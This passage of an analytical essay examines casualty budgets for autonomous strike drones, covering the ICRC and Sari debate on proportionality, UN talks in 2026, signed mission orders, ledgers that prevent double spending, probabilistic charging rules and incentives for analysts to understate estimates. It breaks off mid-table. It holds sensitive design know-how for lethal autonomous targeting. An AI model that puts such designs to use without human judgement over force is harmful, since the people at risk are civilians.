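The opposite concern is that a force may come to treat its casualty limit as an allowance. Suppose 12 casualties remain in the budget on the last evening, and a drone finds the abandoned launcher. Striking it would cause an estimated 4 casualties, so the checker permits the strike. An officer who sees 12 on the screen may conclude that the strike is lawful, even though the launcher has almost no military value.

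The wording used in software could make it easier to confuse the legal test of proportionality with a collateral-damage budget. Kwik and colleagues describe proportionality as setting a maximum for acceptable collateral damage relative to the military advantage, and their system labels an attack that passes the test "legal". If an officer forgot that the maximum depends on the military advantage, it would seem much like a budget. Showing the legal test and the remaining budget on the same screen would add to the risk of confusion.

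The evidence for such a drift is anecdotal. Neither the US soldier's remark about tolls under 10 nor Schmitt's worry about a daily quota in Gaza shows how many extra strikes followed. A budget could instead lead a commander to hold back strikes early in a mission to save it for more valuable targets.

The effect of a budget depends on its size. A budget of 20 estimated casualties restrains a force that would otherwise have caused 60, but a careful force that would have caused 5 could drift towards 20 once its superiors have accepted that figure. This risk is a reason to set the budget low and to require a separate judgement for each strike. It is a weaker reason to have no budget, because officers can misread a per-strike threshold as permission and then apply it any number of times. The checker could also report "within budget" instead of "permitted" or "legal".

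### The ICRC's position and Sari's objection

The ICRC published its position in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with an executive summary and editorial changes. It says machines may carry out some technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision. They must judge each attack in its particular context, because the value of a target and the number of civilians nearby change.

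The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and period of operation.

A casualty budget falls well short of this. If the valley's drones might strike an abandoned launcher, the commander would have to make sure that the permitted harm was not excessive even for that target. The limit for each strike would have to fit the least valuable target that the drones might mistake for a useful one, which could mean a limit of zero. The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians, which would rule out a budget of 20.

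Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, disputes the timing. He argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target, because nobody can assess the harm or the advantage without knowing what the weapon will hit. If the weapon chooses the target after launch, people cannot complete the assessment at activation. Sari sees three ways to deal with this:

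- The weapon sends its information to a person, who makes the assessment. This slows the attack.
- The weapon makes the assessment itself. There is nearly universal agreement that current AI cannot make the judgements this requires.
- The weapon breaks off whenever civilians or civilian objects might be at risk. This demands less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful.

Price tags combine human and machine assessment, since people set the acceptable harm and the weapon estimates the actual harm. Sari quotes Amoroso's view that a calculation made at the planning stage is adequate only for deliberate missions by weapons that cannot loiter. The valley's drones search for two days, so by that standard a planning-stage calculation would be inadequate for them. A casualty budget does not implement any of Sari's three options, and under the third it would count little besides mistakes.

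Sari also rejects the ICRC's claim that people may never delegate legal assessments. He argues that this claim, applied consistently, would make every weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. In his view, the duty to verify targets does not require a human to carry out each step, but people must take part if they can feasibly do the work more reliably than software, other things being equal.

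The ICRC's proposed restrictions partly answer him. If a weapon can attack only warships in an area without civilian vessels, a commander can assess every possible strike without knowing which ship it will hit. This answer doesn't work in the valley, where families move between houses and a launcher may be useless.

### UN talks in 2026

Governments have been discussing these questions in the GGE on LAWS, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The group's mandate is to agree by consensus on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which would cover the valley's drones. The group agreed on the wording only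 provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until all parts were agreed.

Sari discusses a later draft, dated 5 June 2026, which calls for human judgement and control but does not require constant direct control. He points out that the phrase "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human" could mean that a person must make the legal assessment, or only that a person must be accountable for it. Only the second reading would allow software like the COINE framework to decide whether an attack was proportionate.

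At the March session, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the women's peace organization WILPF. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted 66 members of the convention among them. The group's last scheduled session is from 31 August to 4 September, and the convention's Review Conference is from 16 to 20 November, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. In a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said that the report would contain no recommendations and that the conference should decide what happens next. The convention's members decide by consensus, so this support does not guarantee negotiations.

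## A signed mission order that carries a casualty budget

Software can enforce a casualty budget much more easily than it can judge proportionality, because it only has to add estimates and compare the sum with a limit. The closest published design is *Law at the Speed of AI*, which Natasha Blycha and six co-authors released in November 2026. It describes how a commander could sign a mission plan and how a drone could test its own actions against that plan, but its defence chapter contains no casualty budget. Research on databases and on spending limits for software agents provides much of what a designer would need to add one.

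### The mission plan as a set of rules

Under the proposal, a planner pairs paragraphs of the order with exact rules. Each rule gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any required notice. A dedicated chip in the drone tests each manoeuvre before the drone makes it, with or without a radio link. In the search-and-rescue example, four rules run on this chip, and two more run on a headquarters server after the drone reconnects and returns its log. The log links each decision to the officer who approved the plan.

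The chip can allow an act, deny it, escalate it to a named person or forward it to the headquarters server. It forwards an act when a rule depends on information that the device cannot hold, such as the total that several drones have used from a shared budget. A casualty rule that checked this total directly would therefore need a working link to the server for every strike.

The plan can also require two approvals for a class of engagement, for example from a commander and a legal officer whose systems are run separately, so that neither can authorize force alone. The officers still make the judgements about distinction and proportionality.

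Blycha and her co-authors have left lethal weapons to a later paper, but their proposal provides for "aggregate ceilings" on groups of agents, which would be the natural place for a casualty budget. Their sample messages show a simpler limit. A software agent whose credential has an expiry date and a maximum value of 50,000 Australian dollars requests a purchase of 12,000. The reply approves the purchase and still gives the maximum as 50,000. Neither message lists earlier spending, so the maximum works like a per-strike casualty limit.

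Most of the authors work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the architecture. Three of them also work for LexChip, which has applied for a patent on the hardware. They are testing the system in simulations but have not published the results, and they describe its ability to prevent certain failures as a design claim that needs a formal specification. They also acknowledge that a device might forge or suppress its own log. The proposal sets out a detailed format for an order but offers no evidence yet that such an order would work in combat.

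### The fields of the order

Suppose a commander sends four of the valley's drones on a shorter mission with a casualty budget of 12. The order would need at least the fields in the table, whose values are invented.

| Field | Example | Problem if the order omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Order number and version | Order 7, version 1 | A drone may follow an order that headquarters has replaced |
| Total | 12 | Nothing limits the sum of the strikes |
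| Limit per strike | 4 | One strike could use the whole budget |
| Unit of harm | Estimated civilians killed or injured, rounded up for each strike | One analyst may count deaths while another counts deaths and injuries |
| Approved estimators | The public keys of two analysts | The checker cannot tell whose estimates to accept |
| Life of an estimate | Two hours, and never past first light | A night-time figure stays valid after people arrive for work |
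| Expiry of the order | 06:00 on the second day | A drone out of contact keeps its authority indefinitely |
| Missing estimate | Refuse the strike | Software may read a blank as zero |

The order could limit deaths and injuries separately, for example to 4 deaths and 8 injuries. It would then need to forbid the checker from exchanging one for the other, or the checker could use an unused allowance for injuries to permit a fifth death.

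Each signed estimate needs separate fields for the request number, target, weapon and fuze setting, casualty figure and expiry time. If the signature covered only the casualty figure, someone could take an estimate of zero for an empty barn and attach it to a strike on an occupied farmhouse.

### From request to reconciliation

A radio can fail or a computer can crash between any two steps of a strike, so the order of the steps matters. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, work out a safe sequence for AI agents that spend money or use up some other allowance. Adapted to a strike, it has seven steps:

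1. The drone's targeting program requests a strike on a particular launcher with a particular weapon.
2. An approved estimator returns a signed estimate, for example 2.
3. The checker tests the signature, the expiry times and both limits. If the strike passes, the checker moves 2 from the available balance to a reserved balance and saves the change in memory that survives a loss of power.
4. The checker issues a permit for one release of that weapon at that launcher. If the strike has failed any test, the checker refuses it and reserves nothing.
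5. The drone fires. The 2 has counted as possibly spent since the checker issued the permit, even if nobody hears from the drone again.
6. The checker makes the charge final when it has proof of what happened. If the drone released the weapon, the charge is 2. If the weapon never left the drone and the permit can no longer be used, the 2 returns to the available balance.
7. Somebody reconciles the charge with evidence of the actual harm, which may arrive weeks later.

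Zhu and Wang require the parts of a budget to add up to the original amount at every moment:

available + in transfer + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total

Midway through the mission, the figures might be 5 + 0 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 12. The 3 in the uncertain category belongs to a drone that received a permit and then went silent.

If a drone reserves part of the casualty budget and never reports back, Zhu and Wang keep that amount reserved until there is authenticated proof of whether the drone fired, or write it off permanently. Suppose instead that headquarters returns unreported amounts to the budget after ten minutes, and 3 casualties remain. Drone A reserves all 3 and fires, but its report never arrives. Headquarters assumes that the strike failed and gives the 3 to drone B, which also fires. The two strikes have now used 6 when only 3 remained. A longer wait wouldn't help,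 because a missing report doesn't show whether A fired.

Zhu and Wang claim a hard limit only where the system that carries out a payment can stop its cost from exceeding the amount reserved. Strikes cannot meet this condition, because a bomb can kill 7 people even if only 2 casualties were reserved for it.

Reconciliation may therefore push the balance below zero. If 4 casualties remain in the budget and investigators find 5 more deaths than an estimate predicted, the balance becomes −1. The order should then block further strikes until someone with authority issues a new budget. Drones out of contact would not receive the correction and could keep firing.

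### Why a signature cannot keep count

The casualty budget in the signed order stays at 12 throughout the mission, however much of it has been used. If each of the four drones checks strikes against its own copy, each can use the full 12, and the mission total can reach 48. A single drone can also exceed the budget if its computer restarts, loses the running total and reads 12 from the order again.

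Computer scientists call this double spending. Checking the balance before each strike doesn't prevent it, because two drones can read the same balance at once, like the two Israeli officers who each see 480 of 500. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) measured the problem with a counter that started at 6,000. Programs subtracted from it only if they saw a positive balance, but with ordinary database counters they still overshot the limit, and by more when more programs were running.

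Software agents that spend their owners' money have the same problem. Zhu and Wang cite Token Budgets, a project that documented 63 budget overruns in production systems, so these limits are already in use and do fail. Token Budgets uses a budget object that the programming language does not let anyone copy, which works inside a single program. Agent Contracts requires the allowances an agent gives its helpers to total no more than its own, but it checks spending between actions, so one expensive action can still exceed the limit. AIP puts a separate dollar ceiling in each signed token and leaves the software that runs the agent to add up spending across tokens.

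Zhu and Wang tested their own protocol with model-checking software and with simulated crashes between two programs. They make no claims about production use.

### Where to keep the balance

Something outside the signed text has to remember what the drones have spent. The designer has three main options.

| Method | Works without a radio link? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central ledger at headquarters | No | Every strike waits for a reply |
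| Tamper-resistant counter in each drone | Yes | It records only that drone's spending |
| Shares divided in advance | Yes | One drone cannot use another's unspent share |

A central ledger makes the best use of the budget, because any drone can draw on whatever remains. Several linked computers could replace the single server, and *Stingray* (2025) describes a way for such computers to update payment balances without the usual procedure for getting them all to agree. But a drone with no link could not reach any of them.

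A tamper-resistant counter is a chip that keeps its total through a restart and does not let other software reset it, so a drone that restarts does not lose its casualty count. But if four drones each carry a counter that starts at 12, the counters would still permit 48 casualties in total.

Dividing the budget among copies in advance keeps them from exceeding it together. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) traces this idea, known as the escrow method, to work by O'Neil in 1986. Balegas and colleagues built it into a "bounded counter". In their example, a counter stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights to subtract. Three copies of the database receive 10 rights each. Each copy can use its rights without contacting the others, and the total subtracted can't exceed 30. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) illustrates the method with a health system's budget,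 where a purchase needs no outside approval as long as the local share covers it.

The copies can also transfer rights to each other. In the tests by Balegas and colleagues, a copy that ran low requested half the difference between its rights and those of a copy that had more, and no copy transferred more than half of its rights in these background transfers. Delays became more frequent near the limit because the copies had to transfer rights more often. Drones would likewise depend most on their radios when little of the budget remained.

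Zhu and Wang show that this trade-off is unavoidable. If a broken link splits a group in two and both halves are free to use the same unit of the budget, both might use it. For drones that may lose contact, the practical choice is to give each one its own share of the budget, held in a tamper-resistant counter.

### Four drones, a budget of 12 and no radio

Headquarters gives drones A, B, C and D a share of 3 each, along with signed estimates for the known launcher sites. The radio link fails after take-off, and the drones can no longer reach headquarters or one another.

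| Event | A | B | C | D | Charged so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A strikes a launcher with an estimate of 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B strikes a launcher with an estimate of 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Ground fire destroys C before it has fired | 1 | 0 | 3 (stranded) | 3 | 5 |
| D finds a launcher with an estimate of 4 and holds fire | 1 | 0 | 3 (stranded) | 3 | 5 |
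| D strikes a launcher with an estimate of 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 (stranded) | 2 | 6 |

The drones stay within the budget, but they cannot make a strike that the order would have allowed. When D found the launcher, the estimate was 4, within the limit for one strike, and the mission had used only 5 of its budget of 12. With a working link, D could have borrowed 1 from A. The loss of C also leaves a quarter of the budget unusable.

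When the link returns, A can transfer its last 1 to D. C's share is harder to recover. Balegas and colleagues note that operators can reclaim the rights of a data centre that has failed for good, because the system records what each one held. Headquarters has a record of C's share too, but it dates from before the link failed. If C made a strike with an estimate of 3 before ground fire hit it, reissuing its share would let the mission charge 15 against a budget of 12. Headquarters should count the 3 as used unless somebody finds the wreck with its weapons still attached. An expiry time on C's share would prevent further strikes but wouldn't show whether C had already made one.

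The commander could divide the budget differently. Giving 6 each to A and B and using the others as scouts would allow strikes with an estimate of 4, but losing one armed drone could make half the budget unusable. Keeping 4 at headquarters and giving each drone 2 would work well with a good link but badly without one. For the full valley mission, splitting the budget of 20 equally among the eight drones would give each a whole-number share of 2, with 4 left over. Headquarters could also avoid onboard counting by loading only sites with low estimates, as with the precomputed limits on rockets.

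Stranded capacity is a military disadvantage, and it may be a serious one for soldiers who need the strike. But it doesn't put more civilians at risk than the commander accepted, as double spending does. A designer who has to choose between the two errors should therefore accept stranded capacity.

### Who computes the charge

The four candidates differ in speed, information and independence.

| Estimator | Speed | Information | Independence |
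|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon's own software | Seconds | The latest view of the target, but little about people under a roof | Low, because the same system proposes the strike |
| The planning cell | Minutes to hours | Maps, population tables and intelligence reports | Low, because it works for the commander who wants the strike |
| A separate cell outside that chain of command | Slower, unless it works before take-off | The same, if it has direct access to the data | Fairly high |
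| An outside reviewer | Days to months | Little beforehand, but possibly witnesses and site visits afterwards | High, if the military cannot choose or dismiss the reviewer |

The weapon's software is the only estimator that is always available when the link is down. As Zając argues, it has no motive to skew an estimate, though the unit that loads its data may have one.

Using a planning cell is closest to current US practice, and the cell knows the most about the target before a strike. But its analysts are under pressure because they also know how much of the budget remains and how badly their commander wants the launcher destroyed. A separate cell reduces that pressure, much as an observer does on a fishing boat. However, it needs trained staff, and the Department of War now has fewer specialists in civilian harm.

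An outside reviewer is too slow to approve strikes during a two-day mission but well placed to reconcile the charges.

These roles can be combined. The separate cell would sign estimates for known sites before take-off, and an outside reviewer would correct the charges later. During the flight, the drone's software could raise an estimate but never lower it. *Law at the Speed of AI* contains a similar rule for machine-learning components, which may narrow an agent's authority or refer an act to a person but may not widen it. If the signed estimate is 2 and the drone's camera shows six people getting off a bus beside the launcher, the software raises the estimate to 8, and the checker refuses the strike because the limit is 4. If the camera shows an empty yard, the charge remains 2. False alarms would block some strikes, but the software could not free up budget by failing to detect people.

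Under all of these arrangements, the checker verifies signatures, expiry times and arithmetic, but not whether an estimate is true. A second signature would help if the second analyst worked from different evidence. If both analysts relied on the same outdated image of a school, they could sign the same wrong estimate and the checker would accept it.

The log helps here by recording who supplied the figure, which investigators can compare with what they find on the ground. Blycha and her co-authors concede that their system cannot prevent a person from approving an act without evaluating it, though it would also record that person's name.

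### Top-ups and emergency overrides

A commander who has used up the casualty budget may have good reasons to ask for more. An increase would require a new signed message from an authority at least as senior as the one that set the original total. The message would state the reason, the amount added and the new total, so that the signer could see that the mission's budget had risen from 12 to 18.

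If headquarters sends "add 6" to three surviving drones, each may add 6, and the budget grows by 18. Headquarters has to divide the increase and address a separate "add 2" message to each drone. Each message also needs a unique number so that the drone applies it only once, even if the radio delivers it twice.

The larger risk is that approval becomes routine, as it may have done for Rumsfeld and Austin. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes how fatigue can turn human review into a reflex, and proposes a cap on how often the system may refer acts to a person. If requests exceed the cap, the system narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver. A casualty order could adopt the same rule by sending the second budget increase in a day to a higher rank than the first. This would prevent one tired officer from approving five increases overnight, though it would not stop a determined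 command.

An emergency override permits a strike that the balance would otherwise block, usually to protect soldiers under fire. The order should still count the strike against the budget, for the same reason as any self-defence strike, and it must name who may declare an emergency. If the link to headquarters is down, the soldiers under attack could send a signed request directly to the drone from a handheld radio. Anyone who captured the radio could try to send a request too, so the permission should cover a small area and expire within minutes. Two-person approval, which Arkin suggested for overriding his ethical governor, would be safer but may take too long in an ambush.

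A recall cannot reach a drone that is out of contact, so the order also needs a short expiry time. The expiry will ground some drones that have lost their link for harmless reasons.

### Directive 3000.09 and US policy

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. This wording neither requires nor prohibits a casualty budget. A commander who sets the total, the limit per strike and the expiry time exercises some judgement before launch, but people could dispute whether that is an "appropriate" level for a drone that then selects its own targets.

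The directive may be about to change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, there was still no public evidence in November of whether the Pentagon had done so. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. The definition could determine whether the directive's requirements for autonomous weapons apply to the valley's drones.

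Other parts of US policy have moved towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised text describes systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but provides none. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

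The Pentagon is also preparing a single headquarters for its drone forces, the Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026) schedules its initial operations for 1 October 2027. Earlier deadlines cover guidance to the forces, robotics career fields, talks with Congress about the command's legal powers, and the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027.

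## A worked mission: twelve strikes charged to one budget

A mission can kill more people than its budget allows even if the checker adds up the casualty estimates correctly. How often that happens depends on how many casualties the order counts against the budget for a strike whose toll is uncertain.

Suppose the valley's commander signs an order with a budget of 6, and the drones are to attack twelve launchers. Analysts expect an average of 0.5 civilian deaths at each launcher. To keep the arithmetic simple, the budget counts only deaths, and the checker does not round unless a rule requires it. The mission and all its inputs are invented.

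An average of 0.5 deaths per strike is consistent with many different patterns of harm. The calculations below use the Poisson model for its simplicity. It needs only one number per strike, the average *m*, and gives the probability of *k* deaths as *e*⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!. For *m* = 0.5, the strike kills nobody 61 per cent of the time, one person 30 per cent, two people 8 per cent and three or more about 1 per cent. The total for several independent strikes follows the same formula with their averages added together. But the model treats each death as independent of the others, which is unrealistic when a family is asleep in one house.

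### What each charging rule permits

| Charging rule | Charge per strike | Strikes allowed | Chance that deaths exceed 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 12 | 39% |
| 90th percentile | 1 | 6 | 3% |
| 95th percentile | 2 | 3 | 0.1% |
| Worst case, with at most 5 people in reach | 5 | 1 | None, if the maximum is right |
| Joint limit of 5% on the chance of overshoot | Depends on the whole plan | 6 | 3% |

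Charging the mean lets all twelve strikes proceed, because 12 × 0.5 = 6. Over many missions, total deaths then average 6, which is within the budget, but they exceed 6 in about 39 missions out of 100. A commander who told an ally that the mission would kill no more than six people would therefore often be wrong.

A percentile charge is a number of deaths that the strike will probably not exceed. At the 95th percentile, the strike kills that many people or fewer at least 95 per cent of the time. Deaths come in whole numbers, so small changes in the percentile have large effects. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile doubles the charge and halves the number of strikes the budget allows. The rule can also miss rare harm. A strike with an average of 0.05 deaths kills nobody 95.1 per cent of the time, so its 95th percentile is zero. The checker would charge nothing for 120 such strikes,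 even though together they would kill an average of 6 people.

The Poisson model has no worst case, because it gives every number of deaths some probability. Analysts would have to use a physical maximum, such as the number of people who could be within the weapon's reach. The budget covers one strike if that maximum is 5 and none if it is 7. A mistake like the one at Minab could set the maximum at zero even under this rule, which looks like the safest.

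The joint limit applies to the mission as a whole. If *D*₁, *D*₂, … are the deaths from successive strikes, the planner may choose *n* strikes only if

P(*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ > 6) ≤ 0.05.

Six strikes meet this limit, with about a 3 per cent chance of exceeding the budget, but a seventh raises that chance to about 6.5 per cent. Stopping at six keeps the risk lower but leaves six launchers intact. The commander now has to choose both the budget and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and the arithmetic provides no basis for choosing 5 per cent over 1 or 10.

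### Chance constraints in vehicle planning

Engineers call this kind of rule a chance constraint and use it to plan routes for vehicles that might hit something. As *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) points out, a limit on each step is a poor substitute because the risks accumulate. If each of twelve independent steps has a 5 per cent chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is 46 per cent.

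One solution is to divide the risk in advance. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) describes a planner that gives each constraint a share of the permitted risk. It chooses the shares that best serve the plan's objective while keeping their sum within the total. This works well for collisions, where a single event breaks the limit. Deaths in the valley accumulate towards the limit of 6, and usually no single strike exceeds it, so planners cannot simply add up each strike's chance of doing so.

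Under the Poisson model, the chance of more than 6 deaths stays at or below 5 per cent as long as the strikes' mean death counts add up to no more than about 3.28. Headquarters could therefore work out that figure before take-off and have the checker charge each strike's mean against 3.28 instead of 6, so the drone would still only have to add and compare.

Replanning during the mission can cause it to exceed the limit. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) show in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* that if a vehicle's risk budget resets every time it replans, the total risk can exceed the intended limit by a factor as large as the number of steps it plans ahead. Their planner, which they tested in driving simulations and ran on a heavy truck, keeps one running budget. It subtracts the predicted risk of each action, whether or not anything goes wrong, and makes an emergency stop if no plan fits within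 the remaining budget.

The valley mission has the same weakness. Suppose the drones carry out six strikes, headquarters somehow learns the exact number of deaths, and planners then add as many strikes as a new 5 per cent limit allows. They can add six if nobody has died, or two if three people have. Each decision meets the limit when planners make it, but one round of replanning raises the chance that the whole mission exceeds 6 deaths from 3.4 to 5.2 per cent, and further rounds would raise it again.

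### How lawyers treat uncertain harm

Lawyers disagree about whether an unlikely death should count in full, in part or not at all. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose multiplying the value of each person or object at risk by the probability of harm and adding the results. If only deaths are counted, this amounts to charging the mean number of deaths to the budget.

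They contrast this with two manuals written by groups of experts. Most of the experts on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which covers cyber operations, held that an attacker must count expected harm in full and that merely possible harm does not count. A minority wanted less likely harm to count for less, and Schmitt and Schauss agree with them. Under a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, harm counts only if it is "more likely than not".

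That last test would be dangerous in a budget. Each strike in the valley has a 39 per cent chance of killing anyone, which is below the test's threshold, so the checker would charge nothing for any of them. Yet the chance that twelve strikes kill at least one civilian is 99.8 per cent. The manual interprets the rule for a single attack, where ignoring a less likely death may be defensible, and its test was not designed to be added up across strikes.

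Counting harm in full has the opposite problem. The house that holds 40 people one night in ten would count against the budget as either 40 or zero, depending on whether a lawyer called the harm expected or speculative. Schmitt and Schauss object that full counting would unduly constrain attacks, while ignoring such harm would disregard a real risk. Their objection is a good reason to use probabilities when weighing one attack, but it doesn't show how much spare room a budget needs. They also warn against applying their formulas mechanically, as a checker would.

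Their framework also covers the chance that the target itself is civilian. They treat this separately from collateral damage and multiply the probability of misidentification by the probability that the strike kills. Suppose four men stand by each launcher, the strike would certainly kill them, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they are farmers. That adds 0.4 expected civilian deaths per strike, raising the average from 0.5 to 0.9. Twelve strikes would then average 10.8 civilian deaths. Under the usual method of estimating collateral damage, the charge for each strike would remain 0.5.

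### Deaths that come in clusters

Real strikes often kill nobody, and sometimes kill many people at once. *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* (Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues, 2011), a study of reported deaths, found that coalition air attacks without ground fire killed an average of 9 civilians when they killed any. For attacks with bombs alone, the average was 17. Some of these events may have included several strikes, since an event could extend over two calendar dates, and journalists may have missed smaller events. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) found that total deaths per drone strike, including fighters, were also skewed.

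A few strikes can account for much of a campaign's toll. According to Human Rights Watch, two strikes, one on the Saada detention centre and one that killed 84 civilians at a Yemeni port, account for nearly two-thirds of the 238 civilian deaths that the Yemen Data Project recorded for the whole campaign. Human Rights Activists in Iran reports in *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) that the Minab school strike killed at least 168 children. Airwars, which worked on the same report, counts at least 217 children killed in Iran between 28 February and 23 March, so the Minab strike accounts for more than three-quarters of them.

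Suppose deaths are clustered, so that each strike kills either nobody or exactly 9 people. An average of 0.5 deaths per strike then means that each strike has a 0.5 ÷ 9, or one in 18, chance of killing 9 people, and a single fatal strike is enough to break the budget.

| Pattern of deaths, with the same average of 0.5 | Six strikes: chance of more than 6 deaths | Twelve strikes: chance of more than 6 deaths |
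|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 3% | 39% |
| Clusters of 9 | 29% | 50% |
| Clusters of 17 | 16% | 30% |

Clustering raises the risk of overshoot most for the cautious plan, from 3 per cent to 16 or 29 per cent. But with clusters of 17, twelve strikes exceed the budget less often than the Poisson model predicts, because the same average comes from fewer but much deadlier strikes. When they do exceed it, they kill at least 17 people.

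A planner who used a 5 per cent limit and expected deaths in clusters of 9 could not approve any of the twelve strikes, because a single strike has a 5.6 per cent chance of killing 9. The order's limit on each strike's estimate would not help, because an estimate of 0.5 looks small. The order would also need a limit on how many people could die in a strike that went wrong, much as the FAA assesses the consequences of a rocket failure separately from the average risk.

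### Why shared error does not average out

The figures so far assume that the estimated averages are correct. If every estimate is half the true average, perhaps because the population table predates the arrival of refugees, the ledger still shows 12 × 0.5 = 6, but the mission will kill 12 people on average, and the chance of exceeding 6 rises from 39 to 95 per cent. For the six-strike plan, that chance rises from 3 to 39 per cent. The three strikes allowed under the 95th-percentile rule would still have a risk of only about 3 per cent, which is the best argument for a rule that otherwise looks too strict.

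Independent errors are far less harmful than shared ones because they partly cancel. If each estimate is wrong by 0.25 in a random direction, the total for twelve strikes is typically off by about √12 × 0.25, or 0.87. If a common cause pushes all twelve estimates in the same direction, the total is off by 12 × 0.25, or 3. As strikes are added, the combined independent error shrinks relative to the total, while the shared error stays the same proportion of it.

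Errors in military estimates have many shared causes, because analysts use the same density tables, the same software and often the same images. Planners can allow for shared error by estimating how likely their sources are to be wrong. If they see a one-in-five chance that every estimate is half the true figure, the six-strike plan has about an 11 per cent chance of exceeding the budget, and they would have to stop at four strikes to get below 5 per cent. The one-in-five figure is itself a guess, but planners who leave it out are assuming that the table cannot be wrong.

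### How choosing the lowest estimate creates a bias

Estimates can be too low even when analysts are honest and their errors average zero. Planners compare several weapons, fuze settings and times of attack, and pick the option with the lowest estimated harm. That option is often one whose harm was underestimated by chance. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose there are three ways to attack each launcher, each with a true average of 0.5 deaths. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculate that when three options are equally good, the estimate for the best-looking one is too favorable by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Here the error is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 deaths, so the lowest estimate averages 0.33.

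Over twelve strikes, the checker charges about 4 expected deaths to the budget instead of 6. That leaves room for six more strikes of the same kind, if the drones can find the targets. Eighteen strikes would kill 9 people on average, with a 79 per cent chance of more than 6 deaths, even though nobody has deliberately lowered an estimate. With ten equal options instead of three, the lowest estimate would average about 0.19. Software that searches hundreds of release positions, as Arkin's governor might, would be more exposed to this bias than an analyst choosing between two.

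The bias shrinks when the options' true averages differ. If they lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler put the average disappointment at 0.54 standard deviations, and the planner finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. (Their original article gave 0.22 because of an error in their simulation.) Searching for a less harmful attack is therefore still worthwhile, and the law requires it. The mistake is charging the budget the same estimate that was used to choose the attack.

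One remedy is to have a different analyst estimate the chosen attack again using fresh data. The checker then charges the new figure, whatever it is. In the example, the second estimate averages 0.5. Econometricians do something similar when they use one part of their data to pick the best option and another part to estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that a version of this method, cross-fitting, performs best when the options are similar. A second estimate does not help if the planner keeps asking for new ones until one is low.

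Another remedy, explained in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is a Bayesian correction that moves surprising estimates towards the average for similar strikes. If comparable strikes average 0.5 deaths, and their true expected deaths vary as much as the errors in the estimates, an estimate of 0.2 moves halfway to the average, to 0.35. This needs a reliable record of comparable strikes, which the US military does not appear to have.

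### When it pays to shade an estimate

The incentive to understate an estimate deliberately depends on how much military value one more unit of budget would add. Suppose the order rounds each estimate up to 1, so the budget of 6 covers six strikes. The commander ranks the twelve launchers by military value, from 12 points down to 1, and the budget covers those worth 12 to 7. If an analyst falsely reports zero for one of these strikes, the unit can also attack the launcher worth 6, so the false estimate adds 6 points.

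If earlier fighting has left a budget of only 3 for the same twelve launchers, the best one left out is worth 9 points. With a budget of 1, it is worth 11, so the same false zero gains nearly twice as much as it did with the original budget of 6. A low balance alone does not have this effect. If the drones had used 5 of their 6 units on the five best launchers, one more unit in the budget would still add only the launcher worth 6. On the last evening, with no targets left, it would add nothing. Pressure on analysts rises when the budget shrinks faster than the supply of valuable targets.

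Let *v* be the value of a unit of budget, *s* the number of units the analyst hides, *q* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit detects the shading, and *F* the penalty, measured in the same points. Shading gains *vs* and costs *qdF* on average, so it does not pay if

*qdF* ≥ *vs*, or *q* ≥ *vs* ÷ (*dF*).

The table applies this to one hidden unit and a penalty of 30 points.

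| Budget left for the twelve launchers | Value of one hidden unit | Audit rate needed if audits always detect shading | Audit rate needed if they detect half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
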